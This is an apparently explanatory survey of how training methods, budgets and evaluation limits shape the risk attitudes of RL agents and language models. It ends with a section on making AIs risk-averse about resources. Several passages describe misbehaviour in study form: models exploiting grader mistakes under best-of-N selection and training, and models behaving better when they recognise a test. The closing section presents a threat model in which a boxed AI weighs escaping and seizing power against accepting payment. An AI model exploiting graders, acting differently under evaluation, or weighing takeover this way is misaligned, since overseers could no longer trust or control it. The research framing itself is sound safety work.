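Some programs clip the surprise instead of the reward, and DQN's developers clipped both. When the surprise is clipped, the disaster in Hidden Loss lowers the estimate no more than a surprise of −1 would, so V settles at 11.99 however bad the disaster is. Clipping surprises therefore hides the disaster almost completely, whereas clipping rewards made Hidden Loss look worse than Steady.

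### Too little data, or too much trust in it

Sampling can distort an agent's choices even if its updates treat good and bad results alike. Suppose an agent tries each policy once, then always uses the one with the highest average return so far. In 99 cases out of 100, its first try at Long Shot returns −1 and it never tries the policy again. It would do the same if the prize were 9,000, which would make Long Shot's true mean about 89.

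Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The agent corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps using the option and collects more results, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the agent may stop trying the option.

The same agent may also give up Hidden Loss. If a disaster occurs in its first 55 tries, the average falls below 10 and the agent switches to Steady for good. This happens about 42% of the time, even though Hidden Loss has the higher mean. An observer would probably call the agent risk-averse, but unlike real risk aversion, this behaviour goes away if the agent occasionally tries options that look bad.

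Choosing the maximum of several noisy estimates has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent knows that one action is worth exactly 10. Ten others are each worth 9, but the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest of these ten estimates averages about 12.1 and exceeds 10 about 97% of the time. The agent therefore nearly always picks a worse and less certain action, even though it has no preference for risk.

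Q-learning methods such as DQN use the highest estimate for the next situation to update the estimate for the current one, so the error spreads backwards through the episode. A common remedy uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Some programs go further and take the lower of two estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, this subtracts about 0.56 standard deviations on average, which penalises whatever the agent knows least about.

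Whether a trained agent ends up too cautious or too bold depends partly on its data. An agent that acts while it learns will soon find that an option it overrated is worse than it estimated. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't test its estimates this way, so its overestimates may last as long as its underestimates.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO compares a language model's attempts at the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs from group to group, so it scales some groups' scores more than others.

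Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, four using Steady and four using Hidden Loss. In 96% of such groups no disaster occurs, and the scores of 12 and 10 become weights of 1 and −1. If one disaster occurs, its score of −100 becomes a weight of −2.65, while the scores of 12 and 10 become nearly equal weights of 0.41 and 0.35. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no weight in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for eight attempts.

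Averaged over many groups, the four Hidden Loss attempts have a total weight of about 3.8, so training makes Hidden Loss more likely. With a disaster of −100, this agrees with the ranking by average return. With a disaster of −1,000, the mean return of Hidden Loss falls to 1.88, below Steady's, but the total weight is still about 3.8. Without the division, the total weight would be about −16, and training would move the model to Steady.

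The size of a large prize likewise has little effect on what the model learns. In groups split between Steady and Long Shot, training would favour Steady even if Long Shot's prize were 90,000 and its mean 899. The model learns to prefer whichever option usually scores higher within a group, which is close to choosing by the median.

#### Right-or-wrong rewards

When answers are only right or wrong, the division affects how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods maximise some increasing function of p, the chance of a correct answer. Plain policy-gradient training maximises p itself. Training only on the model's correct answers maximises something close to ln p. GRPO, with large groups, comes close to maximising

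2 arcsin √p

whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at either 1% or 99%. Raising one prompt from 90% to 99% therefore counts as much as raising another from 50% to about 71%.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. If the model can learn to answer every prompt, all the functions have the same best policy, though the choice of function may affect training. Otherwise, as with pass@k, the choice affects which prompts improve and is little evidence of risk-seeking.

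Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The division raised the share of the objective's gradient that came from very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In practice, small groups weaken this effect. With eight attempts, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets only 54% of the update it would get in a very large group, because most groups contain no correct answer. Overall, 44% of groups of eight were all right or all wrong and gave no learning signal.

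#### Overconfident forecasts

The division does more harm when the outcome itself is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so honest forecasts score best on average.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and a group of attempts is split evenly between forecasts of 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher than the 80% forecast if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't. The 80% forecast therefore scores higher on average, since 0.8 × 0.12 is less than 0.2 × 0.69. But every attempt in the group faces the same outcome, so dividing by the group's spread makes the two gaps the same size. The 90% forecast then comes out ahead on average, because it scores higher 80% of the time.

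In a simulation with 20 types of event, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.24 with the division and less than 0.01 without it. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. This model's gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

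A model trained this way could take large risks without being risk-seeking, simply because it misjudges the odds.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, arguing that this adapts the size of each update to the prompt. In tests on mathematics problems, the division improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically clear difference to a 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore lose little without it, although the tests did not cover tasks with random outcomes or rare disasters.

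### Agents that must stay solvent

The rules of the task can also create a risk attitude. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the episode ends. The agent maximises its average total reward over a fixed number of rounds, so its objective is risk-neutral.

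With a budget of b, the agent can't lose more than b. A reward of R therefore counts as

max(R, −b)

An agent that goes bankrupt also loses everything it could have earned in later rounds. This encourages caution, which works against the recklessness that the limit on losses encourages.

In their main example, an AI assistant earns points for satisfying a user, who leaves if the running total falls to zero. It has three possible responses:

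| Response | Outcomes | True average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1, always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.9; −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 with probability 0.95; −100 with probability 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has a small budget on the last round, it picks the extreme answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. With the same budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail, since either of the other responses could end the conversation. Once its budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best true average.

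Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For any number of rounds, the agent is risk-neutral if its budget is above some threshold. With a low budget, it is cautious if enough valuable rounds remain and reckless near the end. The same agent can therefore show all three attitudes in a single episode.

The person who deployed the agent may have to bear the full loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that a harsher penalty doesn't help, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. Changing the −100 to −1,000 still leaves the extreme answer worth 9 to the agent. A bonus of more than 8 for asking for detail would make asking the better choice, and a longer planning horizon can do the same. The claim about penalties depends on their assumption that the budget caps the reward. If a designer could subtract the whole loss from the agent's reward, even after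 bankruptcy, that would restore the true averages for the last round.

Five language models also played a simple game. The player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a sure $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds, a player who starts with the flip and then plays optimally ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one who starts with the sure dollar. With ten rounds, the sure dollar is the better start.

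All five models took the sure dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the flip when told to think for as long as they needed, but took the dollar when told to think little. The two non-reasoning models also took the dollar. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this test only as an illustration. The prompt told the models to maximise their expected returns, so the test mainly shows which models could work out that the debt would never fall due.

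### Measured attitudes of language models

Several groups have measured the risk attitudes of finished language models. These tests can't identify which part of training produced an attitude, because models also learn from a great deal of human writing about risk, and developers train many of them to be careful.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and repeated each choice 50 times. The tokens had no value outside the game. The estimated certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result counts as risk-neutral, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a model that switches to the sure amount at 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

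Newer models were also less sensitive to wording and layout. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own figures show the reverse.)

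Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is asked. Results from older models support this explanation, because those models came closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts at once.

Neutrality over tokens did not carry over to large sums of money. The researchers offered gambles that paid half or one and a half times their average, and measured how far below the average each model valued them:

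| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

No single exponential utility fits the models that grew more cautious. A coefficient that produces a 5% discount on the $10 gamble would already produce a 48% discount on the $1,000 gamble.

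Some models valued the token gamble more when playing for themselves than when playing for a human. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human, and Opus 5 at 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5 showed no such difference. When models were told that the tokens would determine something else, such as computing power or money, almost every reliable change was towards caution.

In 13 more realistic scenarios, most models were usually close to neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than take a coin flip between 80 and 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. This choice may not reflect risk aversion, because an agent that prefers less autonomy would also choose 14 over a guaranteed 45.

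All these gambles had even odds, so they are not direct evidence of how the models would treat a 1% chance of a disaster or a prize.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more caution with a different method. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. Each portfolio had a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the researchers fitted the choices to

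score = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Every model had a positive β, meaning it was risk-averse, with values from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Between a portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 and one with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, the fitted scores favour the first if β is below about 0.0046. GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, would therefore lean towards the riskier portfolio, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, towards the safer one.

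The models were mostly older than those Mikaelson and colleagues tested, and the ban on reasoning may explain part of the difference. The topic may matter too, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in Mikaelson and colleagues' pension fund scenario.

Buchanan and Foster's models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but irrelevant details changed how strongly they preferred one to another. Most of the models favoured a particular label when both options were identical. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. These effects matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent between the options.

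*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's attitude to risk from its beliefs about how much risk there is by measuring how its decisions change with the risk it perceives.

The wording of a choice can outweigh all of these effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, four risky choices described either by what would be saved or by what would be lost. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting dilemma. The models chose the same option in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other.

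People also respond to wording. Among 198 students who saw Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, decisions made with little or no extra information differed by 19 points between the two wordings. However, the students always answered the gain versions first, so question order may account for some of that gap.

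## How far such agents can be predicted from tests and models

An evaluator can predict an agent's behaviour by running it many times and counting the results, or by working out what its objective favours in a model of its environment. Both methods are less reliable when the objective depends on rare outcomes, because few test runs include those outcomes and a small error in the model can greatly change the predictions about them.

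### How many test runs it takes

Fifty test runs of Hidden Loss show no disaster 61% of the time, and even 300 runs miss it 5% of the time. Rarer disasters take far more testing:

| Probability of disaster | Chance that 300 runs show none | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | about 3 million |

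After n runs without a disaster, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the probability of one per run is below about 3/n. With fifty such runs, that upper limit is about 6%.

Averages can be just as hard to estimate. Over 100 runs of Long Shot, the average return has a standard error of about 9, larger than the true mean of 8. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 8,000 runs. Tail scores are no easier to estimate. In 100 runs of Hidden Loss, the measured CVaR at the 5% level is 12 if no disaster occurs (37% of tests), −10.4 if one does (37%) and −32.8 if two do (18%). The true value is −10.4, so the measurement is right in little more than a third of tests.

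The amount of testing needed also depends on the agent's objective. Suppose an evaluator knows everything about Hidden Loss except the probability of the disaster, and wants to predict whether a well-informed agent will prefer it to Steady. A risk-neutral agent will prefer Hidden Loss if that probability is below 1 in 56, which takes about 170 runs without a disaster to establish. For a CVaR agent at the 5% level, the probability must be below 1 in 1,120, which takes about 3,400 such runs.

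Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. In that case, one harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence than none, shifting the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

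Better prompts can provide more evidence than extra ones. If a search succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure provides as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But a search that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

A published count of zero is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared one report from each of several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An evaluator can't put these counts into the table above as if they were numbers of independent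 runs.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Testers can find failures in fewer runs by looking for the conditions likely to cause them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting position, using data from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often. Testing from the positions that the network rated most dangerous produced a fall after a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the same approach found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

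This kind of search shows that a failure exists. Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues also used, estimates how often it happens. Suppose the disaster in Hidden Loss happens only on icy roads, 2% of trips are icy, and half of those end in disaster. An evaluator who makes every simulated trip icy will see about 50 disasters in 100 runs. Ice is now 50 times as common as in reality, so the evaluator counts each disaster as one fiftieth of a disaster, which gives the correct rate of 1%. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 100 ordinary runs. But if disasters also happened on dry roads, this estimate would miss them.

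#### Language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

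Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model would answer harmfully if asked many times. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

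For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. An estimate that is accurate for one prompt may therefore be inaccurate for another wording. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The smallest estimates are the least certain, because the researchers checked them against only 10,000 ordinary samples.

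Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version. Their method pauses the original model partway through its answers and uses its internal activations to sort the partial answers by how likely they look to turn harmful. Suppose 5 of 100 partial answers look likely to turn harmful. The method continues 50 copies from that group and 50 from the other 95. Each copy in the small group then has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, so each harmful ending there adds 0.001 to the estimated probability. Poor sorting makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

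Some events are too rare even for these methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested estimators on small transformers for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate. Their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate could do better. An evaluator therefore needs to decide which error is worse before choosing an estimator.

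#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves. They transform the ten highest values to −ln(−ln p), plot them against the logarithm of the number of queries, and fit a straight line. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

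When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries happen to be the worst, and they assume users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

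OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes making the test queries more realistic by taking recent conversations with an older model, removing its last reply and having the new model write another. The median error in the predicted rates of misbehaviour was a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional evaluations, so the new model was less likely to behave better than it would in real use.

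*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that simulating deployment predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed most. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, for which OpenAI recommends targeted searches.

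### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent that plans with a model may be wrong about the probabilities. Lower-tail CVaR gives some protection, because at level α it equals the worst average return that could result if every outcome might be up to 1/α times as likely as the agent believes. At 5%, that is 20 times. For Hidden Loss, the worst case raises the probability of the disaster from 1% to 20%, and the average becomes

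0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 12 = −10.4

which is the CVaR calculated earlier. Steady has only one possible outcome, so it still averages 10.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to episodes with several steps. The paper's method of searching for the best policy has the flaw described earlier, but this result concerns a fixed policy. The factor of 20 is a limit for the whole episode. An error that makes a bad event 20 times as likely on the first step already reaches this limit, while an error spread evenly over two steps can multiply each probability by only about 4.5. A nested objective at the same level allows a factor of 20 at every step, or 400 over two steps, which also shows why nested objectives are so cautious.

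Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in the worst case for CVaR, the model's errors may depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Planners that guard against model error usually assume instead that errors in different situations are unrelated, because a program can then find the best policy efficiently.

CVaR stops protecting the agent if the model is wrong enough. If the disaster's true probability is 30%, Hidden Loss averages −21.6. CVaR can't protect against a disaster that the model leaves out, because twenty times a probability of zero is still zero. It also allows only for errors in probabilities, so it doesn't help if the true loss is 10,000 but the loss in the model is 100.

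Upper-tail CVaR applies the same calculation to the best outcomes, so it magnifies overestimates of the chance of a large gain. At the 5% level, it scores Long Shot as though the prize had a probability of 20%, which gives 0.2 × 900 − 0.8 = 179.2. Overestimating the chance of the prize by 0.1 percentage points therefore raises this score by 18, but raises the average return by only 0.9.

#### Models that are right only on average

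The two-action example from Kastner and colleagues in the first section shows why a risk-sensitive agent can't rely on a model that gets only the averages right. Suppose such a model predicts that Hidden Loss always returns 10.88 and Long Shot always returns 8.01. A lower-tail agent would then choose Hidden Loss, whose true score is −10.4. An upper-tail agent would also choose it and miss the 179.2 that Long Shot offers. Both would act like a risk-neutral agent, and so would an evaluator's simulation of them.

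Kastner and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the full return distribution of every policy is good enough for any objective. Learning such a model is infeasible in practice, so they propose learning one that reproduces chosen summaries of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. An agent using this model can plan reliably for objectives that depend only on those summaries. A developer therefore has to choose at least the family of objectives before training the model. An evaluator who wants to predict the agent's behavior has to check more than its average scores.

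#### Planning for the worst

A model learned from a fixed set of recordings is least accurate where the recordings are sparse. Rigter explains that a policy trained inside such a model learns to exploit the model's errors, since some of them make an action look better than it is. One of Rigter's remedies is to train the model to make pessimistic predictions about actions the recordings don't cover. Another is to give the agent an objective that is averse to risk from both chance and lack of knowledge.

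A planner that prepares for the worst possible model can be too pessimistic, because it ignores how unlikely that model is. Suppose an agent thinks the disaster in Hidden Loss most likely has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but gives a 10% chance to a second model that puts the probability at 5%. A worst-case planner uses the second model, scores Hidden Loss at 6.4 and chooses Steady. An agent that applies CVaR at the 5% level to its uncertainty about both the model and the outcome scores Hidden Loss at 0.6 and also chooses Steady. If the second model's chance of being right is only one in a million, the worst-case planner still chooses Steady, but the CVaR agent scores Hidden Loss at 11.8 and accepts it.

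### When the grader is wrong

Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts also favors answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. If 1% of a model's answers exploit a mistake and these get the highest scores, the top-scoring answer out of 64 is an exploit 47% of the time.

Extra attempts raise the expected quality of the best answer much more slowly than they raise the chance of including an exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on cautious selection, uses the standard result that, if answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 64 attempts to 4,096 raises this limit from 2.9 to 4.1. The same increase raises the chance of including an exploit that appears in 1 answer in 10,000 from 0.6% to 34%.

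#### Thin and heavy tails

A grader may also make errors of every size, so that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The effect of increasing N then depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are extremely rare, as with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring answer usually has both high quality and a lucky error. If the errors have a heavy tail, the top score is more likely to come from one huge error alone, and the winning answer may be no better than a random one.

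*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this in 162 simulated settings with up to 512 attempts. The t-distributions in the table resemble the normal distribution but have heavier tails, especially when the number in the left column is small.

| Distribution of the grader's errors | True quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising |
| Laplace (tails somewhat heavier than normal) | Rises, then levels off |
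| t, 2.5 to 6 | Rises, then falls |
| t, 10 | Borderline within 512 attempts |
| t, 30 | Still rising at 512, but must fall eventually |

The last row shows why a test with steady improvement up to 512 attempts can't establish that improvement will continue. According to the theory, the selected answer's advantage over a random one eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of attempts and ν is the number in the left column. Halving the advantage takes about 6 times as many attempts at ν = 2.5 and about a billion times as many at ν = 30. A decline as slow as the one at ν = 30 may never matter in practice.

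An earlier simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) used up to 65,536 attempts. True quality rose throughout that range when errors were normally distributed, but selection never raised it noticeably when errors came from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite.

Normal distributions aren't always safe, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the two kinds are equally common, wrong answers outnumber right ones by nearly 200 to 1 among answers scoring above 5. A grader can give right answers higher scores on average and still pick wrong ones when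 it has enough answers to choose from.

#### Selection and training

Choosing the best of N answers can make any particular answer at most N times as likely. If a model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, best-of-64 selection returns it at most 64 times in a million. Training has no such limit and can make the same exploit routine, and training for the best attempt rewards the exploit as a success.

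Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the original, measured by KL divergence, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this does not solve the problem when reward errors have heavy tails. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit gets a mistaken reward of a million. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10,000 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N selection avoids the severe form of this failure if the reward's tail is not too heavy. That condition excludes the t-distributions in the table, so the two results don't conflict.

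#### Stopping early and marking down

One response is to select less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the threshold beyond which more selection lowers true quality. It also studies softer rules that favour high scores without always taking the highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a test for when to stop sampling that uses only the grader's scores. The test works best when the scores of right and wrong answers form two separate groups, and may fail when wrong answers score higher on average.

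Another response is pessimism about uncertain rewards, for which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives performance bounds in a simplified setting with normal distributions. A simple version uses several graders and subtracts their disagreement from the average score. Suppose an honest answer averages 0.9 with a disagreement of 0.02, and an exploit averages 1.0 with a disagreement of 0.3. After the subtraction, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.88 against 0.7. If all the graders overrate the exploit in the same way, there is no disagreement to subtract, and the exploit still scores higher.

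Pessimism also penalises good answers just because they are unfamiliar. In the discovery experiments described earlier, Riaz and colleagues did the opposite and rewarded disagreement. This suited those experiments because a program checked every solution exactly, so an odd attempt that failed wasted only computing time. Pessimism is better suited to cases where the reward is a guess, because an unfamiliar answer with a high score is then more likely to be a grading mistake.

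### Predicting the direction and predicting the action

Knowing an agent's objective makes the general direction of its behaviour much easier to predict. Given accurate information about the three example policies, a lower-tail agent at the 5% level will choose Steady and an upper-tail agent will choose Long Shot. These predictions hold even with fairly large errors in the assumed payoffs or probabilities. The upper-tail agent would still choose Long Shot if the prize were 100 instead of 900, and the lower-tail agent would still reject Hidden Loss if the disaster were five times rarer.

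A tail-averse agent's results may also vary less. Steady, for example, returns 10 in every test and every later episode, whereas 100 runs of Long Shot are little help in predicting the next 100. But lower-tail CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so the agent may still choose a policy whose good results vary widely.

Individual choices are harder to predict when they depend on events the agent has rarely seen. Suppose the disaster in Hidden Loss has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and many copies of an agent each learn from their own 1,000 episodes. About 37% of the copies never see the disaster, so they score Hidden Loss at 12. The others estimate its probability at 1 in 1,000 or more and give Hidden Loss a CVaR of 9.8 or less. As a result, about 37% choose Hidden Loss and 63% choose Steady, even though all the copies have the same objective and environment. Risk-neutral copies would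 almost all choose Hidden Loss, because they would switch to Steady only after seeing at least 18 disasters in 1,000 episodes.

An evaluator who can inspect what each copy has learned could tell the two groups apart. One who sees only their objective could not.

Agents are also harder to predict when their behaviour depends on past luck. An evaluator needs 100 predictions to cover a risk-neutral agent in 100 situations, but 5,000 if the agent also responds to its stock and the stock can take 50 values. Ordinary tests rarely put the agent far behind its target, where some objectives produce the most reckless behaviour. If the stock is an explicit input, the evaluator can test this case by starting episodes with a very low stock. If the agent instead infers how well it is doing from a long record of earlier events, the evaluator has to construct a convincing record of failure.

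## Should AI systems be made risk-averse about resources?

The agents in earlier sections are cautious or bold about their return. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to be cautious about resources instead, meaning money, computing power and other things that help with almost any goal. They hope an AI with harmful goals would then accept a small but likely payment rather than gamble on seizing power.

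The idea goes back at least to 2011, when Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The research institute where both had worked later released the recording and transcript (MIRI, 2014). Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have since developed a much more detailed proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026).

### The argument

Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, describes a new AI stuck in a box. If it tries to escape, it expects an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. The AI prefers the universe to the reward, but it will still cooperate if it values the reward more than 80% as much as the universe.

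Whether an AI prefers a small guaranteed share of resources to a chance of getting them all depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful to it. Suppose an AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for all the copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything, but if the copies would fill the universe, it prefers the 10% chance.

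Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that AIs with many different goals would turn out risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, and that designers could strengthen the tendency. Thornley and MacAskill don't rely on it arising by itself. Their standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn every unit of resources into one more paperclip, which makes it risk-neutral about resources. They want developers to train the risk aversion in, as a backup in case the AI's goals turn out badly. The argument then has four premises:

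1. The AI has goals that its developers did not intend, and resources would help it pursue them.
2. It values resources with sharply diminishing returns, so a modest amount is worth nearly as much to it as the whole universe.
3. A rebellion might fail, and an AI that rebels and fails gets nothing.
4. The AI thinks the developer is more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed.

If all four hold, the AI does better by its own standards when it takes the payment.

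The first premise also requires small amounts of resources to be useful to the AI. A few hundred dollars is of little use to an AI that wants permanent protection from being switched off, or one that expects to fight a winner-takes-all war. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would remove many such goals. An AI that understood what money can buy, and still valued every extra paperclip equally, would keep making the wrong choices in training. They therefore want to use real resources rather than a made-up score, since an AI could learn to be cautious about points while remaining risk-neutral about everything else.

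### How large the payment has to be

Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. The AI assigns probability q to the developer keeping a promise to pay it x if it cooperates. Its utility for wealth w is 1 − exp(−αw), the risk-averse exponential utility from earlier sections with α = −λ.

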